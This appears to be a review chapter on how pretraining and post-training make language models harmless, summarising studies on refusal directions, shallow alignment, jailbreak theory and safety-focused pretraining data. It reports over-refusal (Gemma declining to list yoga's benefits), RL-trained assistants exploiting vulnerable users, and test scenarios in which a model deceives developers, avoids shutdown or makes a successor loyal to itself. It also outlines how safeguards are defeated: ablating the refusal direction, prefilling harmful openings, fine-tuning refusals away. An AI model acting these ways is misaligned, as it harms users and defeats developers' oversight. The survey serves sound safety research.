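Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. Each of this model's 24 layers contains a part called an MLP block, which holds 4,096 pairs of vectors. The first vector in each pair, the key *k*, responds to a pattern in the activations *x*. The second, the value *v*, is what the block adds to the activations when the key responds:

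MLP(*x*) = Σ *m*ᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ = σ(*x* · *k*ᵢ)

When *x* matches a key poorly, the function σ gives a number near zero, and the key-value pair adds almost nothing. Each value vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Adding *m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ multiplies a token's weight in the model's prediction by exp(*m*ᵢ *e* · *v*ᵢ), where *e* is the vector that represents the token.

Lee and colleagues looked for the pairs involved in toxicity by training a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations. They then picked out 128 value vectors that pointed in much the same direction as the classifier's vector. One of these mainly promoted words like "delusional" and "arrogant", and several promoted swear words. The vectors contributed to toxic output, since subtracting one of them from the activations lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 especially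 provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

The team next trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Small changes throughout the model had shifted the activations so that they matched the toxic keys less well. If *e* · *v*ᵢ is 0.5 for some insult and *m*ᵢ falls from 4 to 1, the same vector goes from multiplying the insult's weight by about 7.4 to multiplying it by about 1.6. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic vectors, and they could make the model toxic again by reactivating those vectors.

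The experiment shows that preference training can cut toxicity by more than half and leave the components that produce it almost intact. But DPO didn't preserve these vectors in particular, since it barely changed any of the model's parameters. The model was also small and old, and DPO training stopped after about 6,000 pairs. Much heavier post-training might change more.

### Refusal as a direction

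Refusal also turned out to be simple to control. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and activations vary in how far they lie along it.

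Erasing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities, which fits the view that refusal is a fairly small addition to what a model learns in pretraining.

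The result is not specific to RLHF. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all the Qwen and Yi models they studied, which they classify as aligned by fine-tuning, and in all the Llama and Gemma models, which they classify as aligned by preference optimisation. Base models also refuse some requests, so post-training may have strengthened something already there.

The direction was not the only thing that restrained these models. With it removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests in one benchmark without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the two model families respond differently to system prompts in general, and that the wording of these prompts doesn't fully explain the difference.

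Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model couldn't do. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of internal features, with other features affecting the style of each kind of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues in which families of directions could control refusal. Arditi and colleagues had therefore found one effective way to switch refusal off, but not the complete mechanism.

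### Where refusal sits in the parameters

Identifying a direction in the activations doesn't show which parameters produce it. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that a small share of the model's parameters should be enough. They reason that a model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge it needs, so safety training only has to teach it to recognise such requests and give one of a few stock refusals.

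Li and Kim disabled small groups of units in two Llama chat models. In Llama 2 7B Chat, disabling 1.3% of the units raised the average success rate of attacks from 10% to 66%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by just over one percentage point. Disabling 14.8% of the units, chosen because they seemed redundant, raised attack success by less than five points. The model thus needed the first group of units for refusal but hardly needed them for ordinary tasks.

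Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parameters from safety-trained models into matching models without that training and counted how many refusals this restored. They tested the models on 30 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks, all of which the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered.

| Model family | Parameters copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
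|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Attention | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen | MLP | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Llama | Attention | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama | MLP | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The attention parameters, which let the model draw on earlier tokens, restored far fewer refusals than the MLP parameters did. When Zong and colleagues copied four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 were the best starting point in all six searches.

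Refusal in these models was still not entirely local. Copying all the MLP parameters restored only 4 of 30 refusals for the Llama model on SGXSTest, and copying additional layers sometimes reduced refusals. Some of what the safety-trained model had learned evidently depended on parameters working together. In the Qwen family, copying the MLP parameters also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests. The counterpart in that family had already learned to imitate a reasoning model, so this comparison doesn't start from a raw base model.

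### The first few words of an answer

Lin and colleagues found that chat models differ from their base models most at the start of an answer. For harmful requests, this difference could be most of what safety training achieves. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on harmful answers to 330 requests. The KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest.

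The chat models' answers also began in very similar ways. Llama 2 Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Qi and colleagues then gave the base models openings like these and let them finish the answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the results harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
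| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When the base models' answers began with the first five words of a refusal, the models were about as safe as their chat versions on this test. Pretraining had already taught them how to continue a refusal, so post-training could get nearly the same score just by making them start one.

A model trained this way may have learned little about what to do once its answer has started harmfully. As Qi and colleagues supplied longer openings of harmful answers, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

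The formula for ideal RLHF doesn't predict such shallow training, because its rule for the odds between two whole answers also applies to two continuations of the same opening. Suppose the starting model stops and refuses 1% of the time after a harmful opening, and doing so earns 3 points more reward than carrying on. With *β* at 1, ideal training would raise that rate to about 17%. But real training rewards only answers that the model writes. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from. SFT has the same gap because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally write examples in which an assistant begins to help with a crime and then refuses.

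Developers can write such examples themselves, and when Qi and colleagues trained a model on them, it became more robust to several common attacks. The order of training can matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains on its data in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers. Shallowness therefore depends on the training method, and the Llama 2 and Gemma results may not hold for assistants whose developers have trained against it.

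### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may recognise that a request is harmful and still give a harmful answer. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that recognising harm and refusing depend on separate directions in the activations. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal gets clearer as a harmful answer goes on. But it appears mainly when researchers interrupt the answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The activations for the answer's own words carry a much weaker signal, which may help explain why the model continues the harmful answer.

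The signal that separates harmful from harmless requests can survive the loss of refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three assistants after further training had removed most of their refusals. A simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly using the models' activations. The researchers fitted a new classifier to each version of each model, so the result shows that the information was available, but not that the models used it. They also found that one of the retrained models often began with a refusal and then gave harmful content. For such a model, Qi and colleagues' short openings would offer much less protection.

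Models that refuse equally often can also differ in what underlies their refusals. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen 1.5 at each of three sizes on the same 1,000 examples of safe answers. Only one copy at each size had first been trained on 1,000 harmful answers. After the safety training, both copies had attack success rates near zero.

The researchers then translated the activations at various points into the 20 words most strongly associated with them. An AI judge counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, such as "phishing". The copies with a harmful past had more of these words. They also became unsafe faster at first when both kinds of copy later received the same harmful training.

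The difference in word counts was small, only about 0.1 words per list of 20 even at the size with the largest gap. A model may also need to represent phishing to refuse to help with it, and the judge had to distinguish that from a harmful use of the same idea. The difference in how quickly the copies became unsafe is easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues used SFT, so their results are evidence that one round of fine-tuning can hide the effects of another, but only indirect evidence about RLHF and pretraining.

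### Why models might drift back towards pretraining

If post-training mostly hides harmful tendencies, further training should be able to expose them. Qi and colleagues note that a small amount of training on harmful examples can undo a model's refusals and, more surprisingly, that training on harmless data can also weaken them.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, since a token to which it assigns probability *p* can be encoded in about −log₂ *p* bits. Training can therefore be seen as fitting several datasets into one compressed form. When that fit has to change, the model achieves the best overall compression by preserving its fit to the largest dataset.

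Their theorem covers a model trained on a large dataset *D*₁, which stands for pretraining, a much smaller one *D*₂, which stands for alignment, and an even smaller addition *D*₃. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two, and let *l* be the size of *D*₃ relative to *D*₂. Then

dγ₂/d*l* = Θ( *k* · dγ₁/d*l* ), where *k* = |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|

Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, adding new data damages the fit to the alignment data on the order of 10,000 times as fast as it damages the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

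The theorem depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that the patterns in each dataset follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers name as its main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. Recent training can have far more influence than its share of the data would suggest, as shown by how much a short round of post-training changes the model's behaviour.

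The experiments give the idea some support. In the first, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a base model during SFT. Training later snapshots on the output of earlier ones gave a lower training loss than the reverse in every comparison, across three Llama models and three datasets. On the safety data, though, some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2419 against 0.2439. The later snapshots had also received more training on similar data, which might have lowered their loss regardless of which snapshot's output they were trained on.

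The second experiment is more relevant to safety. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep initially and then levelled off. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't limited to safety training.

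The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. Both trends fit the compression argument. If they continue, they would be a problem for developers, who keep training larger models on more text.

However, these tests measured how safe or positive the answers were, not how closely the model resembled its base version. A model trained on unsafe answers will become less safe whether it is returning to its old behaviour or learning something new. Training on neutral data and comparing the result with the base model would be a better test. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the effect systematically across all of pretraining and alignment. Their argument also implies that harmlessness learned in pretraining should be harder to erase.

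### A theorem about jailbreaks

Even if no one trains the model further, a harmful tendency that survives post-training may come out under the right prompt. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, present a theorem under which such prompts are unavoidable. They split each prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on building a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker can change only the query. The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

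- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query affects only how likely each one is.
- The model still gives meaningful answers after alignment, and the harmful answers it learned in pretraining remain among the possible ones.
- By changing the query, the attacker can move the model's answer probabilities a distance of up to ε towards harmful answers.

A jailbreak succeeds if harmful answers reach a total probability of at least *p*. This threshold can be low, because an attacker who tries about 1/*p* times can expect one harmful answer. The theorem states that the attacker can find a jailbreak with probability at least

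1 − γₛ · (1 − Φ(*a* + √(*n* − 1) · ε))

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *a* is larger when more of the possible answers are harmful. γₛ measures how densely alignment concentrates models in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach. It is 1 if the models are spread evenly over all the possible ways of dividing probability among the answers.

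Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 100 of them harmful, with *p* = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. Then Φ is about 0.93. If γₛ is 1, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 93%. If γₛ is 10, this lower bound falls to about 30%, and at 15 it is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Good safety training is supposed to concentrate models in the safe region, and with so many possible answers, γₛ could be far higher than 15. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that resists every attack of a given strength.

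The theorem also doesn't prove that a model can still produce harmful answers after alignment, because its second assumption already includes this. Su and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to aligned models that gave harmful answers when researchers changed only how they sampled from them. They also argue that training with a KL penalty never reduces an answer's probability to zero, as the formula for ideal RLHF implies. But a nonzero probability can still be far too small to matter. The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find a working prompt, since it takes the attacker's strength ε as given. It also covers only single prompts, not long conversations like those with Sydney.

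Su and colleagues also propose a change to RLHF and DPO that tests the influence of the starting model. The usual penalty keeps the trained model's answers close to the SFT model's. For harmful requests, their penalty instead compares the trained model with the SFT model given an added instruction to follow ethical standards. This resembles context distillation because a prompt's effect becomes part of the training target.

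On the HarmBench benchmark, the average success rate over 11 kinds of attack was 44.5% for the SFT model, 42.0% after ordinary DPO and 37.0% after the modified version. Su and colleagues used the same comparisons for both kinds of DPO, so the further drop came from the safer reference. The modified version scored slightly lower on general quality than ordinary DPO but higher than the SFT model.

### When later reinforcement learning rewards harm

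Ji and colleagues trained their models on answers that other people or systems had written. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the harmlessness the model already has can limit what it learns. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studied this in 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

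The models talked to simulated users and received rewards for satisfying them. Half the users were exploitable because they preferred replies that pleased them in the short term, even if the advice was bad. In one published example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the trained assistant replies "Go for it!" A safer reply could also earn a high reward, for instance by being warm and personal. A separate AI model rated the replies for harmfulness, and the researchers compared the ratings for exploitable users with those for the other users.

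Whether larger models behaved better depended on the setting. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as a life coach (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues trace this reversal to differences between the settings, such as the role the model played and how it could tell which users were exploitable. There were also exceptions within settings. For example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as a life coach resisted exploiting users for the first half of training, then became more exploitative than the two smaller Qwen models.

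The protection they describe comes from what the model already tends to write. Each model wrote five replies per prompt and learned from the differences in their rewards. A model that starts out harmless rarely writes harmful replies, so this training has few to reinforce, though longer training would give it more chances. RLHF can seldom reinforce safe answers that a model hardly ever writes, for the same reason. Eshuijs and colleagues find that training on answers the model didn't write bypasses this protection.

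This suggests that added alignment may last longer under some kinds of later training than others, but it is hard to say how much of the protection came from safety training, because all 11 models were already assistants and differed in pretraining and post-training as well as size. Their scores on a standard jailbreak benchmark barely correlated with how much they exploited users in any of the three settings. Sycophancy scores were a better predictor in the general advice setting, where models that were less sycophantic at the start became less exploitative. A developer who tests only for refusals could therefore miss which assistants are likely to learn harmful behavior later.

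## Building harmlessness into pretraining

The most direct way to measure how much the base model contributes to harmlessness is to vary only the pretraining text and give every model the same post-training. Each version of the text needs its own pretraining run, which is expensive, so most of the models in these experiments are small.

### Labelling text as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of using judgements about text in pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text. For the toxicity experiments, a classifier scored every sentence of that text.

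Conditional training was the most successful method overall. The researchers put a "good" marker before each sentence whose score passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before every other sentence. The model learned to predict the text in the usual way. If *c* is the marker and *x* the sentence after it, the model learns *P*(*x* | *c*), so it learns one set of predictions for clean text and another for toxic text. To generate text, the researchers started the model with the good marker. CTRL, the labelled model that Gehman and colleagues tested, used the same principle, but Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked much better on short segments than on whole documents.

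When the models wrote without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The researchers then had InstructGPT search for prompts that drew out toxic text. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained model was up to ten times less toxic than the standard one, although its toxicity scores were still rising. It did about as well as the standard model on tests of ability.

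To compare this with later fine-tuning, the team stopped standard pretraining after 50% or 90% of the tokens and used the markers only for the rest. Neither version matched the model trained with markers from the start. In a similar experiment on leaking personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers for only the second half, and 0.0023 with markers for only the last tenth.

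However, the model with markers throughout had also seen two to ten times as much labelled text, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more feedback. Korbak and colleagues themselves link alignment to the quantity of feedback. They also used supervised fine-tuning for the comparison, after trying reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and leaving it out because its results weren't competitive. The study therefore doesn't show that conditional pretraining beats well-tuned RLHF.

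### What models learn from writing about AI

A base model may also form expectations about how an AI assistant behaves from what people have written about AI. Much of that writing describes systems that deceive their makers or seize power, and it now includes Sydney's transcripts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it more likely to take misaligned actions, such as deceiving developers or avoiding a shutdown, when told that it is an AI. In the paper's terms, such training would worsen the base model's "alignment prior" for an AI assistant.

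The models had 6.9 billion parameters. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining, which took about 20,000 hours of work by an H100, a chip made for AI. The four main models differed in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
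- The misalignment model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that take harmful actions. These made up about 1% of its training text.
- The alignment model read the unfiltered text plus a similar amount of synthetic text about AI systems that face the same kinds of choice and act well.

Other language models wrote almost 15 million of these documents, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The documents described what an AI did and why it rejected the alternative.

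For the test, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals while deceiving the people who check it. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. The researchers held back the other 1,503, drawn from a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over.

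The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The last two rows are for extra models trained on synthetic text only during a short additional stage at the end of pretraining.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misalignment text throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Alignment text throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
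| Misalignment text at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Alignment text at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. The effect also appeared on the textbook questions, so the alignment model hadn't just memorised the right answers. But both sets of questions concern the same sorts of danger, and the benefit was much smaller when the examples were less similar to the test. Tice and colleagues also added AI companions to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* and wrote stories about a virtuous fictional being. These stories worked much less well than the main documents, and the team suggests the biggest reason may be that the main documents were more similar to the test.

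Broader measures of personality gave similar results. The alignment text lowered the model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but made little difference to general traits such as agreeableness. The experiment is thus good evidence that pretraining can teach a model how an AI should act in situations like those it has read about, but weaker evidence that pretraining can give the model a good character in general.

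### What the multiple-choice test measures

Each question has two options, so random guessing would produce a misalignment rate of 50%. Always choosing the first option would too, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The unfiltered model's rate of 45% is close to this, and Tice and colleagues found that this model had the strongest bias towards an option's position. The model may often have had no clear preference, so its score doesn't show that ordinary web text makes a model favour betraying its developers 45% of the time.

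The same problem affects the misalignment model. Its 51% on the article questions is what guessing would produce, and its rate on the textbook questions was almost the same as the unfiltered model's. Adding bad examples at the end gave clearer evidence that they can do harm, because it raised the rate to 73.5%, well above what guessing would produce.

The filtered model's 31% is also harder to interpret than the alignment model's 9%. Tice and colleagues could run each version only once, and they reused the unfiltered model's main pretraining from an earlier project. Chance differences between runs could account for part of the 14-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, but they are unlikely to account for the 36-point gap between the alignment and unfiltered models.

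Choosing the letter beside a good action is much easier than acting well over many steps, and midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the format. The researchers say that their models are too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks, so the scores measure what a model predicts an AI would do. They don't cover toxic language or compliance with dangerous requests. Among the failures of deployed systems, the tests most closely match harmful actions by agents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

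### What survived identical post-training

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's. SFT used 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and DPO used 270,000 pairs of answers, including 26,000 on safety. The researchers then repeated the article questions with a system prompt that called for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the alignment model chose it 9% of the time.

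For the unfiltered model, post-training and the system prompt together lowered the rate by about 11 points. Adding 1% alignment text to pretraining lowered it by another 25 points. On this test, the choice of pretraining text had a larger effect than post-training.

But the synthetic documents used in pretraining covered deception and power-seeking, the subjects of the test questions, while the safety examples in post-training mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests. Post-training on deception and power-seeking might have closed much of the gap, and Tice and colleagues accept that the mismatch complicates any comparison between the stages. The result mainly shows that post-training aimed at some harms can leave others roughly as they were after pretraining.

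Post-training may even have reduced the alignment model's advantage. It multiplied the unfiltered model's odds of a misaligned choice by about 0.63. The same factor would have lowered the alignment model's rate of misaligned choices from 9% to about 6%, but the rate stayed at 9% with the system prompt and rose slightly without it. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the same mismatch in the safety data.

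After post-training, the misalignment model chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model, with or without the system prompt. This suggests that reading about bad AI doesn't simply make a model worse. A model that has often seen a kind of behaviour may be easier to train away from it. Timing also seems to matter, because bad examples added late in pretraining did leave the finished model worse than the baseline.

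Nobody has a good explanation for the effect of timing. At the start of midtraining, the misalignment model's rate fell substantially, even though the share of misalignment documents in its training text hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain the drop.

Adding alignment text late in training also worked well. One model was trained on only about 500 million tokens of it, a tenth of the main alignment model's amount, in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, it chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the main model (presumably without the system prompt, since the rate with it was 9%). A developer could therefore add this stage to an existing base model without repeating months of pretraining.

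However, this success makes it less clear what "pretraining" contributes. The late stage used roughly 4 billion tokens and came just before SFT, so a sceptic could reasonably call it an extra round of post-training on documents instead of conversations. Its effect still counts as base alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment has to start early.

The alignment text modestly reduced the model's ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% with alignment text throughout and 47% with it added late. The better prior persisted through further fine-tuning on harmless data, but it didn't prevent emergent misalignment, the broadly malicious behavior that training on insecure code can produce. The study also didn't include the reasoning-focused reinforcement learning that large developers now use, so the prior might fade under heavier post-training.

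### Removing toxic text makes it harder to recognise

Filtering is the more obvious way to make pretraining safer, and developers already do a lot of it. But it removes the examples from which a model could learn to recognise harm. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of two large corpora made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at identifying it. Filtering for quality made a model both worse at identifying toxicity and more likely to produce it.

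In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues studied what happens to such models after detoxification. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, up to 25% of the data. For each mixture, they trained two models from different random starting points. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, the set of prompts about minority groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

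| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The 4chan text made the base model more toxic, as expected, but after SFT or DPO, the models pretrained on it were less toxic than those that weren't. The difference was small for SFT and large for DPO. On RealToxicityPrompts, the DPO-trained model scored only 1.5 points below its base model when the pretraining data had no 4chan text, but 33 points below when it had 10%. How much alignment post-training adds can therefore depend heavily on the pretraining data.

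The formula for ideal RLHF and DPO doesn't predict this reversal, because it implies that if two models get the same rewards, the one that starts out more toxic should stay more toxic. But the formula doesn't cover new prompts, and these models were trained on general preference data and then tested on new prompts. The 4chan text may have changed how well the preference training generalized to them.

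Li, Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the directions in a model's activations that stand for concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measure the overlap for a concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If toxicity overlaps with some harmless concept by 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the harmless concept's direction. Removing toxicity then damages something else. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rarely seen kind of sequence had a high overlap, which fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

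To look for a similar effect in the real models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the models' activations. On average, the classifiers were slightly more accurate for the model trained on the most 4chan text, and that model had more parts where they were especially accurate. Steering, the last treatment in the table, shifts the activations at 30 such parts away from toxicity as the model generates text.

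The benefit of adding toxic text generally weakened when 4chan posts made up more than about 10% of the data, and the researchers warn that the best share will differ for other models. Strong steering cut the ToxiGen score to 2.6, but it also made the 4chan-trained model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The 4chan text alone gave no protection against automated jailbreaks, which succeeded 82% of the time against the untreated model with 10% 4chan text and 80% of the time against the one without. With strong steering, the rates fell to 38.5% with 4chan text and 46% without it.

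### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the subject matter of harmful documents but change how they present it. *Safety Pretraining* describes this approach for a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. Classifiers gave each document a risk score from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote documents with low or moderate scores to explain their risks or context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The worst documents became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and gets a refusal with reasons. The researchers then turned those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved.

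Before any instruction tuning, these changes cut the rate of unsafe completions in testing from 44% for the standard base model to 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Both kinds of model then had nearly identical instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Afterward, attacks on both succeeded almost 0% of the time, so an ordinary test would have shown no benefit from the different pretraining.

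The benefit appeared again when the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. After this fine-tuning, attacks on the standard model succeeded 38.8% of the time. The table shows attack success rates for models pretrained on other versions of the text and fine-tuned the same way.

| Pretraining text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
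| With rewritten unsafe documents | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With educational articles as well | 20.0% |

The full method also puts warning tags in unsafe passages during pretraining, and it can use a search procedure that avoids text likely to lead to a tag. It reduced the rate to about 8%, while using the tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at around 30%.

The researchers think filtering alone made matters worse because the model never saw unsafe text and so couldn't learn how to respond to it. That fits Li, Chen and colleagues' findings, but the difference was only five points. The safest documents may have differed from the rest in subject and style, so the lack of unsafe text may not be the only cause. The larger improvements came from adding refusals and moral explanations, which gave the model examples of good conduct, much as Tice and colleagues'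 documents did.

### When filtering still makes sense

Despite these results, there is still good reason to filter some harmful documents out of the training text. A model has to recognise insults to avoid them, but it can't provide a weapon recipe that it never learned and can't work out. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research in which careful filtering left models with little knowledge of selected technical subjects, and they expect filtering to remain useful in some cases.

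Filtering can also miss text that lets a model infer a harmful answer. Li, Tang and colleagues found this using invented medical facts. Some of their passages state what a drug does, and others name a drug that produces a given outcome. After they removed the passages that name a drug that causes a harmful outcome, attacks that supplied the first word of an answer still succeeded 30.6% of the time. The model could reverse what it had learned about side effects. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

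Rewriting did worse than filtering here, with the same attack succeeding 43.0% of the time. This may be because the rewritten passages still linked the drug to the harm and only called the act dangerous. The refusal dialogues in *Safety Pretraining* also show how an assistant should respond to a harmful request. Whether rewriting helps probably depends on whether the new text only adds a warning or shows the model a better response.

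### Training a model to check its own text

Because filtering and rewriting both left gaps, Li, Tang and colleagues wanted a model to detect when its own writing became unsafe. *Beyond Safe Data*, from June 2026, describes their method, safety reflection pretraining. The researchers divided pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words. After each segment, they inserted a classifier's label of "Safe" or "Unsafe" and the type of harm, if any. They put an end-of-text marker after each unsafe label, so the model learned to stop there.

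They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens, then used the same kind of verdict in SFT. A comparison model was trained on verdicts only in post-training. The model trained on verdicts in both stages caught 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the other model, but 5.1% of its warnings were false, compared with 2.2%.

The habit of checking also lasted longer in the model with verdicts in pretraining than in the model that had learned it only in post-training. Both kept the habit after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful answers quickly erased it from the second model. The first model was also harder to attack by supplying the start of a harmful answer, because it could evaluate the text that followed.

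These fine-tuning tests assumed that the model's owner controlled the process, mixing a little of the original SFT data, such as 30 examples, into the new training data and adding a marker to each prompt to trigger the model's check. Without either measure, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out both measures, so pretraining with verdicts offers little protection against someone determined to misuse one.

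The advantage of starting in pretraining might also shrink as models grow. The researchers tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and pretraining with verdicts gave better results at every size. But models trained on verdicts only in post-training became much better at detecting unsafe text as they got larger. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need the verdicts only in a later part of pretraining.

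### Transferring safety to another model

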